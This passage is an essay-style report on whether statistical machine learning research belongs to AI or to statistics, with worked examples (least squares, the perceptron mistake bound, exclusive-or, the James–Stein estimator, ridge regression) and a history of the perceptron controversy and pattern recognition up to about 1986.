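# Whether statistical machine learning research counts as AI research or as statistics

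## What is in dispute: the aims of AI, statistics and machine learning

Machine learning (ML) is the study of computer programs whose performance improves with data or experience. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots depend on it. ML developed among researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), but much of its mathematics comes from the older field of statistics. Since the 1950s researchers have disagreed about how to classify certain work, such as a new formula for predicting from data, a bound on how large such a formula's errors can be, or a proof that no formula can perform better than some limit. Some count this work as progress in AI, while others consider it statistics done in a computer science department.

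The dispute arises partly because "AI" names both a goal and a field. The goal is to build machines that do what requires intelligence in people. John McCarthy, who introduced the name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, still defended that goal in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and said the ultimate aim was to make programs that solve problems as well as humans do, though he conceded that many people in particular research areas are much less ambitious.

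The field of AI consists of the people, conferences and departments that use the name. Stone, Brooks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021), in *An Operational Definition (Annotated)*, part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, allow that one can define AI as what AI researchers do. They list statistics among the "allied fields" whose progress has helped AI, which makes it a neighbouring field. A companion page, AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), describes the AI effect, in which people stop calling a technology AI once they grow used to it. Whether work is called AI today is therefore a poor guide to whether it was AI research when someone did it.

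The American Statistical Association's *ASA Newsroom* describes statistics as "the science of learning from data", and also of measuring and communicating uncertainty. Much of it is statistical inference, which means drawing conclusions about a population or a mechanism from data and stating how uncertain they are. Prediction, by contrast, means giving the value of an unseen outcome from observed inputs, and is judged by the error on new cases. Statisticians do both, but not equally. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, observed that many disciplines use statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation and assume that a model that explains well will also predict well.

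Definitions of ML have changed. In Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook, a program learns if its performance on a class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. Statistics is not part of that definition, and a program that got better at chess by storing its old games would satisfy it. By 2015, Michael Jordan, who held posts in both computer science and statistics at Berkeley, and Mitchell were describing ML as the intersection of those two fields and as central to both AI and data science. This report concerns statistical machine learning, which treats learning as estimation from random samples and studies the resulting error.

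### A line through three points

The method of least squares belongs to everyone in this dispute. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, traces regression, the fitting of an outcome to one or more inputs, back to Gauss and Legendre in the early 1800s. Take the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,2), and look for the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps as small as possible. The average of the x values is 2 and the average of the y values is 5/3, so the slope is

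$$b = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The line must pass through the point of averages, so its value at x = 0 is 5/3 − 1 = 2/3. At x = 4 its value is 2/3 + 2, or about 2.67. Least squares is an estimator, a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity or function, and here the guess is the slope of 0.5.

A statistician asks how uncertain the slope is. The line misses the three points by 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6. If the true relation is a straight line with independent, normally distributed noise of constant spread, those misses imply a standard error of about 0.29 for the slope. With only three points, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3.2 to 4.2, so the true line could slope downwards.

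An ML researcher wants to know how large the error will be on new points. The average squared error on the three existing points is only 0.056, but this makes the line look too accurate because it was fitted to those same points. A fairer check leaves out each point in turn, fits the line to the other two, and predicts the missing one. These predictions miss by 1, 0.5 and 1, so the average squared error is 0.75, more than thirteen times as large. Efron similarly distinguishes between a prediction rule's apparent error and its true error. Both misses of 1 occur at the end points, which lie one step beyond the data used to predict them. x = 4 also lies one step beyond the data, which is a reason to distrust the prediction of 2.67 there.

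An AI researcher asks what a machine could do with the line. Suppose x is the load on a warehouse robot in kilograms and y is its stopping distance in metres. A robot about to carry 4 kilograms can now leave itself 2.67 metres to stop. Whether that makes it a better robot depends on whether it can detect that a wet floor has made the line wrong, plan a route that allows for the stopping distance, and use the same learning method for other tasks. The standard error and the prediction error are relevant to these questions but are not enough to settle them.

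These people may all be minimising something, but not necessarily the same thing. A loss is the penalty for a single error, such as the squared gap used above. Risk is the average loss of an estimator or predictor over the data it might meet. *Machine learning and statistical inference in microbial population genomics*, a review for biologists, bases the choice of loss on the scientific question. It recommends minimising the risk of estimation to understand a causal process, and the risk of prediction to perform well on a task where the right answers are known.

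Efron illustrates the difference with the records of 812 very sick newborns at an African facility, 207 of whom died. He fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to eleven measurements made at entry. It predicted the wrong outcome for 18% of the babies and showed that six of the measurements had a statistically significant link with death. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among hundreds of decision trees grown on random resamples of the data, had an error rate of about 17%. But the forest is built only to predict, so a doctor who wanted to know which measurements matter would have learned less from it. A random forest did much better on a prostate cancer study of 102 men, with 6,033 gene measurements for each. Trained on half the men, it classified 50 of the other 51 correctly. Efron, a statistician, sees such algorithms as continuing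 the regression tradition and as a powerful addition to the statistician's tools.

Some research in this area yields no predictor at all. An impossibility result is a theorem that no method of a given kind can achieve a stated goal under stated conditions. The statistician Larry Wasserman, in *Rise of the Machines*, an essay on what ML means for statistics, gives an example from joint work with Martin Azizyan and Aarti Singh. Someone downloads a million web pages with pictures of cats and dogs and labels 100 of them by hand. Do the other 999,900 help? ML researchers had proposed many methods for exploiting unlabelled data, and the three authors asked when such methods could work. They considered a family of situations in which, roughly, the inputs bunch together near some low-dimensional shape and the outcome varies smoothly along it. With n labelled examples and d input variables, every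 estimator that uses the labelled examples alone has a worst-case risk of at least

$$\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{2/(d-1)},$$

where C is a constant. Given enough unlabelled examples, some estimator that uses both kinds achieves $(C/n)^{2/(2+\xi)}$, where ξ is a positive number smaller than d − 3. The gap is enormous. With 21 input variables and ξ = 2, a hundred times as many labels cuts the second quantity tenfold. To cut the first one tenfold takes ten billion times as many. No ingenuity with the labelled data alone gets around that, so long as the conditions hold.

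### Three separate questions

People who argue about how to classify machine learning (ML) research tend to conflate three questions: whether ML is part of AI, whether it is part of statistics, and whether a given result advances the goal of AI.

ML is usually considered part of AI. *What is Machine Learning?*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, calls it a subfield of AI that uses statistics and computer science, and McCarthy listed learning from experience among AI's branches. Older definitions made the link depend on the system's task. One that Williams (2006) showed to a lecture audience in *Machine Learning and Statistics* reserves the term for changes in systems that do tasks associated with AI, such as recognition, diagnosis, planning and robot control. Under that definition, the same method, such as fitting a line through three points, would count as ML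 in a robot but not in a spreadsheet.

Many people also consider ML part of statistics. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* (2022) reports the common opinion that ML is "simply statistics" under other names. Wasserman calls the two fields "identical in intent" and welcomes ML researchers as a second group of statisticians. *Advances in Agentic AI* (2025) defines ML as a branch of computational statistics and AI as ML plus marketing. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) holds that all learning is inference.

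O'Connor (2008) made the best-known objections in a blog post, *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!*. O'Connor agreed that the fields "aren't very different" but pointed to parts of ML that owe little to statistics. A support vector machine separates two classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin, which can be explained without probability. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions, and the data it receives depend on those actions. Within a year O'Connor had disowned much of the post. The point about support vector machines is weaker than it looks, because predicting how often the boundary will misclassify new cases requires probability. The point about reinforcement learning is stronger, though statisticians have long studied experiments in which early results determine what to try next.

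ML can belong to both AI and statistics, as biochemistry belongs to both biology and chemistry. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of citation patterns, treats ML as a subfield of AI throughout but also suggests that modern ML may be, at its core, high-dimensional statistical inference.

A result can belong to the field of AI without advancing the field's goal. Chess programs were central to AI, yet McCarthy complained that they had substituted huge amounts of computation for understanding, and that competition had crowded out science. McCarthy also denied that computability and complexity theory, the branches of mathematics that establish what computers cannot do at all or cannot do quickly, are the keys to AI. McCarthy considered them relevant but thought they did not address AI's fundamental problems, because people cannot solve every case of the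 problems these theories prove hard either, and AI needs programs as capable as people. Someone could make the same objection to a theorem about what no estimator can achieve. The reply would be that a limit on learning from labelled data applies to any machine that has to learn from such data, however clever its design.

### Four tests

People who classify research as AI or not AI rely on one of four tests, usually without saying so. The first is what the researchers were trying to do. Statistics as a discipline would fail this test, since statisticians, according to *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025), do not share the overarching goal of imitating humans. The second is which techniques the research uses. Alexander, Gaskell and Davies (2026) apply this test in *Reflections on the Future of Statistics Education in a Technological Era* when they describe their discipline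 as moving towards approaches that were not traditionally part of it. The third is who did the work and where they published it, and the fourth is whether anyone builds the result into an AI system.

The theorem about cats and dogs shows that these tests can lead to different conclusions. Its aim was to establish the conditions under which a type of estimator works, which does not require an intelligent machine. The method was to bound the worst-case risk, which is standard statistical theory. The community test is inconclusive, because Wasserman came to the topic partly through colleagues in a machine learning department, but the paper appeared in *The Annals of Statistics*. By use, the theorem could well count as AI research, because an engineer with few labels and many pictures needs to know whether the unlabelled ones are worth collecting.

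Each test has a weakness. If use in AI is enough, then least squares was AI research in 1805, and so was calculus. A strict test by aim would exclude much of what AI researchers do, since McCarthy thought many of them had smaller ambitions. A test by method is weak because methods move between fields. On Wasserman's account, ML researchers began with expert systems and avoided probability, but within a few years had taken up some of the most advanced tools in statistics. A test by community can be checked, but its answer depends on which department happened to hire the author.

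### What hangs on the answer

Machine learning and statistics differ in funding. The statistician Robert Tibshirani wrote a joking glossary of ML terms and their statistical equivalents, which O'Connor reproduced in a post. "Weights" become "parameters", "learning" becomes "fitting", and a large grant is $1,000,000 in machine learning but $50,000 in statistics. A commenter on the post pointed out that computer science grants also pay salaries and buy researchers out of teaching, so the gap is narrower than the joke suggests.

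The dispute affects jobs and credit. Wasserman, who had served on hiring committees in both fields, found that ML students apply with many papers on many topics, while statistics students have little beyond a thesis, and warned that the two groups now compete for the same jobs. Wasserman also named subjects, including sequential game theory, that started in statistics but that ML researchers now dominate. *AI Education in Higher Education* (2025) describes confusion in both industry and academia about where the expertise lies, so an employer who needs someone to judge a prediction system may not know which kind of expert to consult.

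The choice of test also changes measurements of AI progress. Counting every paper on a new estimator as AI research makes the field look larger, and perhaps faster-growing, than counting only work aimed at intelligent machines.

The definition of AI also matters in law. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) used a survey of AI researchers and a review of policy documents to compare definitions. Researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, while policymakers compared systems with human thinking and behaviour. The paper cites earlier research in which city employees did not regard automated licence plate readers as AI, although the readers rely on optical character recognition. Officials who work from an unclear definition cannot tell which systems a new law covers, and anyone applying the European Union's definition of an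 AI system has the same difficulty. A rule that covered every program fitted to data would include a straight line fitted to three points, while one that required human-like thought could leave out licence plate readers that are already in use.

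## 1955 to 1975: learning machines, the limits of the perceptron, and Stein's estimator

AI researchers planned to study learning before the field had held its first meeting. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted ten people to spend two months working from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They listed seven topics, none of which was statistics. Under "Neuron Nets" they asked how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts, and judged that the partial results so far needed more theory. Under "Self-Improvement" they supposed that a truly intelligent machine would improve itself, and that researchers could probably study this in the abstract. They came closest to statistics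 when they suggested looking for machine methods of forming abstractions from sensory and other data, which a statistician could have read as a description of estimation.

Three of the four proposers had already worked on learning. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had simulated nerve nets on computers, and Claude Shannon had results on designing machines that learn. A theorem about what a net of neurons can learn was therefore AI research by the founders' stated aim.

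It is less clear how much we can conclude from their list. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the name was a marketing term from the start. On this account, the proposers needed a name that would cover the diverse problems they hoped to work on, appeal to a funder, and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the neighbouring study of control and communication in animals and machines. If so, the list records what four people happened to be interested in, and the fact that it omits statistics shows little about what building an intelligent machine requires.

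### A checkers program that adjusted its own scoring

Arthur Samuel of IBM studied machine learning in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but was not told how much each one mattered.

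The program chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated the positions that could arise a few moves later, scored them, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum,

$$\text{score} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{16} f_{16},$$

plus a separate term for the advantage in pieces. Each f compared the two sides in some respect, such as mobility. Samuel kept the piece term out of the learning because it defined the task. With its sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away checkers.

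The other weights had to come from play, and nobody was labelling positions as good or bad. Samuel therefore treated a score obtained by looking ahead as more trustworthy than one obtained from the board alone. At each turn the program compared its stored score for the previous position with the score it now obtained by looking ahead, and Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier position had been better than the weighted sum indicated, so the terms that counted in its favour deserved more weight. For every term the program kept a running correlation between the sign of that term's contribution and the sign of delta, and it set the weights from these correlations. For example, if the correlation for mobility was between three and four times that of another term, mobility got eight times the weight.

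The program also chose which terms to use. After every move, the term with the lowest correlation received a mark. A term with eight marks moved to the back of a reserve list of 22, and the term at the front of the list replaced it. In practice games, one player, Alpha, kept adjusting its weights while its opponent, Beta, kept its own fixed throughout each game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a drastic change meant to escape a formula that small changes could not improve.

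The learning method in Samuel's checkers program is close to regression. The board features are the inputs, the later score is the outcome, and the program estimates coefficients from correlations and drops the variables that contribute least. Unlike in textbook regression, the positions are not a random sample, because they depend on how the program plays, and the outcome comes from the same formula that the program is meant to improve. Samuel wanted learning to replace much of the detailed work of programming, and was not trying to contribute to statistics. He refused to improve the program's play by giving it standard openings, since that would have taught him nothing about learning. A version that only memorised positions, some 53,000 of them, reached the level of a better-than-average novice. Samuel's sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, replaced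 the weighted sum with a table-based method that worked much better but still could not outplay checkers masters.

Samuel contrasted his approach with a "Neural-Net Approach", in which rewards and punishments would train a randomly connected network. He thought this should lead to general-purpose learning machines, whereas his own method needed reprogramming for each new application. But he thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off.

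### Rosenblatt's perceptron and the bound on its mistakes

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, was already building a learning machine. His perceptron had a grid of light sensors he called a retina, a layer of "association units" wired to the sensors, and a response unit that added up the association units' weighted signals. Only those weights changed with experience.

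An input to the response unit is a list of numbers x, and each input has a correct label y, either +1 or −1. The unit multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. It answers +1 if the sum w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. After a correct answer the weights stay as they are. After a mistake they change by the rule that Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, set out as

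$$w \leftarrow w + y\,x.$$

With two examples, (2,1) labelled +1 and (1,2) labelled −1, the rule starts with both weights at zero. The sum for (2,1) is 0, which counts as a mistake, so the weights become (2,1). The sum for (1,2) is now 2 + 2 = 4, which gives the wrong answer, +1, so the rule subtracts (1,2) from the weights and leaves (1,−1). With these weights, the sum is 1 for (2,1) and −1 for (1,2). Both answers are right, so the learning stops after two mistakes.

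The perceptron eventually stops making mistakes if some line through the origin, or a plane in higher dimensions, separates the two classes and every input lies at least a distance γ, called the margin, from it. If the longest input has length R, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many examples there are and whatever their order.

The proof sets two facts about the weights against each other. Let u be the direction at right angles to the separating line, with length 1, so that y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example. Each correction adds yx to w, which raises u·w by at least γ. After M mistakes, u·w is at least Mγ. Meanwhile w can only grow slowly. A correction changes its squared length by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The term 2y(w·x) cannot be positive, because the answer was wrong, and |x|² is at most R², so after M mistakes the squared length is at most MR². As u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed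 the length of w. Therefore

$$M\gamma \;\le\; u\cdot w \;\le\; \|w\| \;\le\; \sqrt{M}\,R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

In the example R² is 5 and γ² is 1/2, so the bound is 10 mistakes, against the two that occurred.

The argument comes from Albert Novikoff of the Stanford Research Institute. In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, Novikoff (1963) called the theorem "one of the most often re-proved results in the field" and hoped that his short proof would put an end to the re-proving. His version established only that the number of corrections is finite. The explicit count, which course notes such as *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) now give under his name, comes from tightening his two inequalities. The Navy paid for the report, and its distribution list included Rosenblatt and Minsky. Novikoff referred readers to a textbook on games and statistical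 decisions for the geometry.

There is no probability anywhere in the proof. It concerns mistakes on the examples the perceptron meets, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them. To predict new cases is a different matter, and here Mohri and Rostamizadeh need a statistical assumption: that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Given T such examples and M mistakes, they show how to pick one of the weight settings that the perceptron passed through so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases is at most

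$$\frac{M}{T} + 6\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{2(T+1)}{\delta}}.$$

At 95% confidence, this guarantees an error rate below about 22% with ten mistakes in 10,000 examples, and below about 2.5% with ten mistakes in a million. Guaranteeing that Rosenblatt's machine would work on future examples required statistics, although building it and proving Novikoff's theorem did not.

### What a single unit cannot compute

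The mistake bound holds only if a separating line exists. Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert studied when it does not, and published the results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The smallest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ fires when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. To compute exclusive-or it must satisfy

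$$
\begin{aligned}
0 &\le t && \text{(both inputs off: stay silent)}\\
w_1 &> t && \text{(only the first on: fire)}\\
w_2 &> t && \text{(only the second on: fire)}\\
w_1 + w_2 &\le t && \text{(both on: stay silent)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Because t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

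Rosenblatt's machine could handle this case, because an association unit wired to both inputs can detect when both are on. Minsky and Papert therefore proved a more general result about parity, which is whether the number of active points on the retina is odd (exclusive-or is parity for two points). They showed that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its association units is connected to every point. This undercut the design's appeal, which was that many small units, each connected to only part of the retina, could together recognise a property of the whole image. They also proved that deciding whether a figure is in one piece requires units connected to more and more points as the retina grows. An ordinary digital computer can do both tasks easily by working step by step.

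These impossibility results differ from the theorem about pictures of cats and dogs, where more labels would reduce the error. More data does not help with exclusive-or, because a single unit cannot represent the function. Adding a second layer solves the problem. One unit can fire when at least one input is on, another when both are on, and a third when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers in the 1960s knew that networks with several layers were more powerful in this way, but they lacked a good method for training them.

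### How much the theorem had to do with the decline

According to the popular story, the perceptron's promoters made extravagant claims, Minsky and Papert refuted them, and AI researchers turned to symbolic methods, which use explicit rules, logic and search instead of fitting models to data. Minsky encouraged this story, telling an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those".

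Some claims for the perceptron were extravagant. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the press event of July 1958 at which the Office of Naval Research presented the project. A simulated perceptron correctly classified 97 of 100 squares as being on the left or right of its field. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later machines to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The perceptron could not have distinguished the squares from triangles of about the same size scattered in the same way, because it grouped figures by how much they overlapped on the retina, not by their shape. Rosenblatt admitted this in print, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen problems that perceptrons had still to overcome, so the machine's limits were public before the 1969 book about them.

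Olazaran found that neural network research was already in crisis by 1965 or 1966, before the publication in 1969 of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, the book popularly blamed for its decline. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas, where the same learning methods worked well. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for a neural network project called Minos ran out in 1966, and the group turned to robotics within symbolic AI. Minsky had been making many of his arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, so they could have harmed the field before the book appeared. But both groups had a more immediate problem in that they could not train networks with several layers.

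Minsky and Papert had no theorem about those networks. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called for research to confirm or reject it. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that the book had analysed a temporary handhold as if it were the finished structure. Readers nonetheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, and Papert later conceded that AI researchers had used it that way.

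Funding also favored symbolic AI, which was backed by ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer projects $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Minsky and Papert were open about wanting to influence such choices. Papert wrote that there had been "some hostility" behind their research and that funds were being dissipated on misleading applications. Rosenblatt kept working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but died in a boating accident in 1971.

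Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that the official reading of the proofs resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own system for allocating resources. This conclusion partly reflects his method, since he starts from a school of sociology which holds that evidence never settles a scientific controversy by itself. He also gives too little weight to the lack of a training method, which was a real technical obstacle. But his chronology does not depend on the sociology, and it is hard to see how a book could have caused a collapse that began three or four years before its publication. The theorem seems instead to have given funders and many researchers a respectable reason for a decision they had already made. Papert himself was uneasy with the standard history. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*,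 an essay on connectionism (the later name for neural network research), he remarked that it gave him a part in a "romantic story" with fairytale resonances.

### Pattern recognition becomes a separate field

Pattern recognition lost favour within AI along with neural networks. Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, later recalled four issues that had divided early researchers: symbols or continuous quantities, problem solving or recognition, psychology or neurophysiology, and performance or learning. As Olazaran reads this account, AI had by about 1965 chosen symbols, problem solving, psychology and performance. Researchers who wanted machines to recognise printed letters or spoken words by learning from examples had made the opposite choice on most of these issues.

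Pattern recognition became a field of its own. The journal *Pattern Recognition* began in 1968, and an international conference followed in 1973. That year Richard Duda and Peter Hart published *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*, which was a standard textbook for decades. Its half on classification opens with Bayesian decision theory, which shows how to choose the class with the lowest expected loss if you know how often each class occurs and how its measurements vary. The book then covers estimation, for when you have only samples. It includes the perceptron and the linear discriminant that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Both compare a weighted sum with a threshold, but Fisher computed the weights from the averages and spread of each class instead of correcting mistakes one at a time.

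Hart's best-known theorem shows how far the subject had moved towards statistics. In 1967 he and Thomas Cover analysed the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the label of the most similar case on file. They proved that with unlimited data its error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any method could achieve. The paper appeared in an engineering journal, the *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*.

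Judged by its research community, this work was engineering. But Duda and Hart both worked at the Stanford Research Institute, where Hart also helped develop A*, a search algorithm that became a staple of symbolic AI. The same people there were doing work that the profession was beginning to treat as two separate fields.

Bender observes that in lean periods for AI, research on particular tasks such as speech and image processing continues, often without being called AI. Pattern recognition fits this pattern only partly, because it gradually separated from AI while ARPA was funding AI generously, and it lost the label because others had taken it. Countries also differed on what counted as AI. In his 1973 review of AI for the British government's Science Research Council, James Lighthill treated computer-based research on the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas and gave it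 as much attention as symbolic AI, according to Olazaran.

### Stein's estimator

In 1961, while engineers were still trying to build bigger perceptrons, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula unrelated to machines. It estimates k unknown means from one noisy measurement of each, where the measurements are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The obvious method is to use each measurement as the estimate of its own mean, which gives a total risk, or expected sum of squared errors, of k. With one or two means, any estimator that does better than this for some values of the means does worse for others. With three or more, the James-Stein estimator has a lower total risk whatever the true means are.

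Call the measurements X₁ to X_k, and choose in advance any point μ as a guess at where the means lie. In the form given by Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, and with one common guess for all the means, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i = \mu + \left(1 - \frac{k-2}{S}\right)(X_i - \mu), \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(X_i-\mu)^2.$$

The formula moves every measurement towards μ by the same proportion. Noise makes the measurements more spread out than the true means, and S measures the total spread. If S is close to what noise alone would produce, the proportion is large. If S is very large, most of the spread must come from the true means, and the formula barely changes the measurements.

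Take ten means that are all truly zero, and guess μ = 0. The separate measurements have a total risk of 10. The James–Stein estimates are the measurements multiplied by 1 − 8/S, and since the truth is zero, their total squared error is

$$\left(1-\frac{8}{S}\right)^2 S = S - 16 + \frac{64}{S}.$$

S is the sum of ten squared standard normal variables. Its average is 10, and the average of 1/S is 1/8. The risk is therefore 10 − 16 + 8 = 2, a fifth of the obvious method's risk.

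A guess of zero was perfect here, but a poor guess does no harm to the total. Efron and Morris give the general bound

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; k - \frac{(k-2)^2}{k-2+\sum(\theta_i-\mu)^2},$$

where the θs are the true means. If each of the ten means is one unit away from the guess, the risk is at most 10 − 64/18, or about 6.4. If each is ten units away, it is at most 9.94. The advantage fades but never becomes a loss.

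The guarantee holds even if the ten quantities are unrelated, which seems absurd, but it covers only their total error. The estimate of a single mean that lies far from the rest can be much worse. According to Efron and Morris, when k means are estimated together, its risk can be up to about k/4 times that of its own measurement. Someone who cares about one particular quantity has good reason to leave it out of the pool.

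Bradley Efron and Carl Morris tested the formula on baseball. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and tried to predict each player's batting average (hits divided by times at bat) for the rest of the season. After a transformation that gave every average roughly the same variance, they used the players' overall mean as the point to shrink towards. The formula kept only 21% of each player's deviation from it. Three of the players show what this did:

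| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

On the transformed scale, the early averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken estimates 5.01. Shrinking gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. It did slightly worse for Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter whom Efron and Morris had deliberately included as a hard case. When they limited how far the formula could move any one player's estimate, their prediction for Clemente became .351, very close to what he achieved.

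Efron and Morris picked the baseball problem to illustrate the method, which weakens it as evidence. Still, they judged the estimator as an ML researcher would, by its errors on cases it had not seen. They reported that this "powerful new statistical weapon" had not brought the rush of applications one might expect. Statisticians distrusted a criterion that added up errors on separate problems, and were used to methods that worked well enough. John Tukey, one of the most influential statisticians of the time, had said in 1972 that the savings in practice would not exceed 10%, but in the baseball data the saving was about 70%.

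### Shrinkage, ridge regression and weight decay

Modern ML depends heavily on regularisation, which means limiting how closely a model fits its data so that it does not follow the noise. *Statistics at a Crossroads* (He, Madigan and colleagues, 2019) is partly right to credit Stein's theory with bringing statisticians to regularisation.

Ridge regression is the simplest example. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proposed it under that name in 1970 for regressions in which some inputs are almost copies of others. Least squares can then give one input a huge positive slope and its near-copy a huge negative one. Hoerl and Kennard's method amounts to choosing the slopes b that minimise

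$$\sum_i (y_i - b\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j b_j^2,$$

so that large slopes carry a penalty whose strength is λ. When the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, ridge regression simply divides every least-squares slope by 1 + λ. James and Stein's formula with μ = 0 also multiplies all the estimates by one factor, and the two coincide if λ = (k − 2)/(S − k + 2).

Stein's guarantee does not carry over to ridge regression, however. If λ is fixed at 4, every estimate shrinks to a fifth of its size. When all ten true means are zero, the total risk is only 0.4, compared with 2 for Stein's estimator. But if the squares of the true means add up to 100, the risk rises to 64.4, while that of Stein's estimator stays below 10. Stein's result depends on using the data to set the amount of shrinkage. Hoerl also had a different purpose when he published the idea behind ridge regression in a chemical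 engineering journal in 1962, which was to stabilize slope estimates. He and Kennard cited Stein's work as related to theirs, but their method did not derive from it.

Weight decay, which neural network researchers took up in the 1980s, is further removed. A network learns by many small steps, each of which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error L on the training examples. With weight decay, each step also shrinks the weights slightly:

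$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L,$$

where η is the size of the step and ∇L is the slope of the error. For a single linear unit with squared error, this settles on the ridge regression answer. The mathematics is the same, but that is no evidence of borrowing. Anyone who has watched weights grow without improving the predictions has reason enough to shrink them.

Samuel used shrinkage towards zero to keep his checkers program stable, and published the method two years before James and Stein's formula appeared. When a new term entered the program's scoring formula, its correlation after one move was bound to be either +1 or −1, which made the program's play change abruptly. Samuel therefore calculated as if the term had already been in use for some time, usually with a count of 16, and had shown no correlation. One agreement then produced a correlation of 1/16 instead of 1.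 He had no theorem about when shrinkage helps or how much to shrink.

The direct influence of Stein's estimator is easiest to show within statistics. Efron and Morris extended the formula to measurements with unequal variances and used it to estimate rates of toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador. In 1981 Stein published a way to estimate an estimator's risk from the data alone, and in the 1990s David Donoho and Iain Johnstone used it to decide how much to shrink the components of a noisy signal. Neural network researchers learned a more general lesson, that a deliberately biased estimate can have a lower total error. Widrow and Michael Lehr made a similar point about the perceptron in 1990, in a passage that Olazaran quotes. They called a single unit's inability to compute every function "a strength rather than the fatal flaw" that critics had seen, because limited capacity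 helps a network to generalise.

Nobody called Stein's estimator AI research in 1961, when the paper appeared in the proceedings of a Berkeley symposium on mathematical statistics and probability. If later use decides the matter, it became AI research a quarter of a century later, and only if the people who built neural networks drew on it, which is doubtful for weight decay. Asking instead whether the theorem explains why a technique in AI systems works would not help, because the theorem concerns independent normal measurements of known variance, and the weights of a network with several layers are nothing like that. Samuel's sixteen imaginary moves were AI research from the day he wrote them into the program, whatever their later use, because they were part of an attempt to make a machine learn.

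## 1975 to 1995: machine learning forms within AI and takes in statistics

When pattern recognition separated from AI, research on learning went with it. Langley (1986), in *On Machine Learning*, the founding editorial of the journal *Machine Learning*, recalled that AI researchers had concentrated instead on representation (how to write knowledge down for a program) and performance (how to make the program use it). By about 1980, that choice was slowing the development of expert systems, AI's main commercial product. These programs gave specialist advice by following hand-written rules, which a programmer had to extract by interviewing a specialist. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimated that this method produced a few rules per person per day, while a system might need hundreds or thousands.

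### A workshop, a book and a journal

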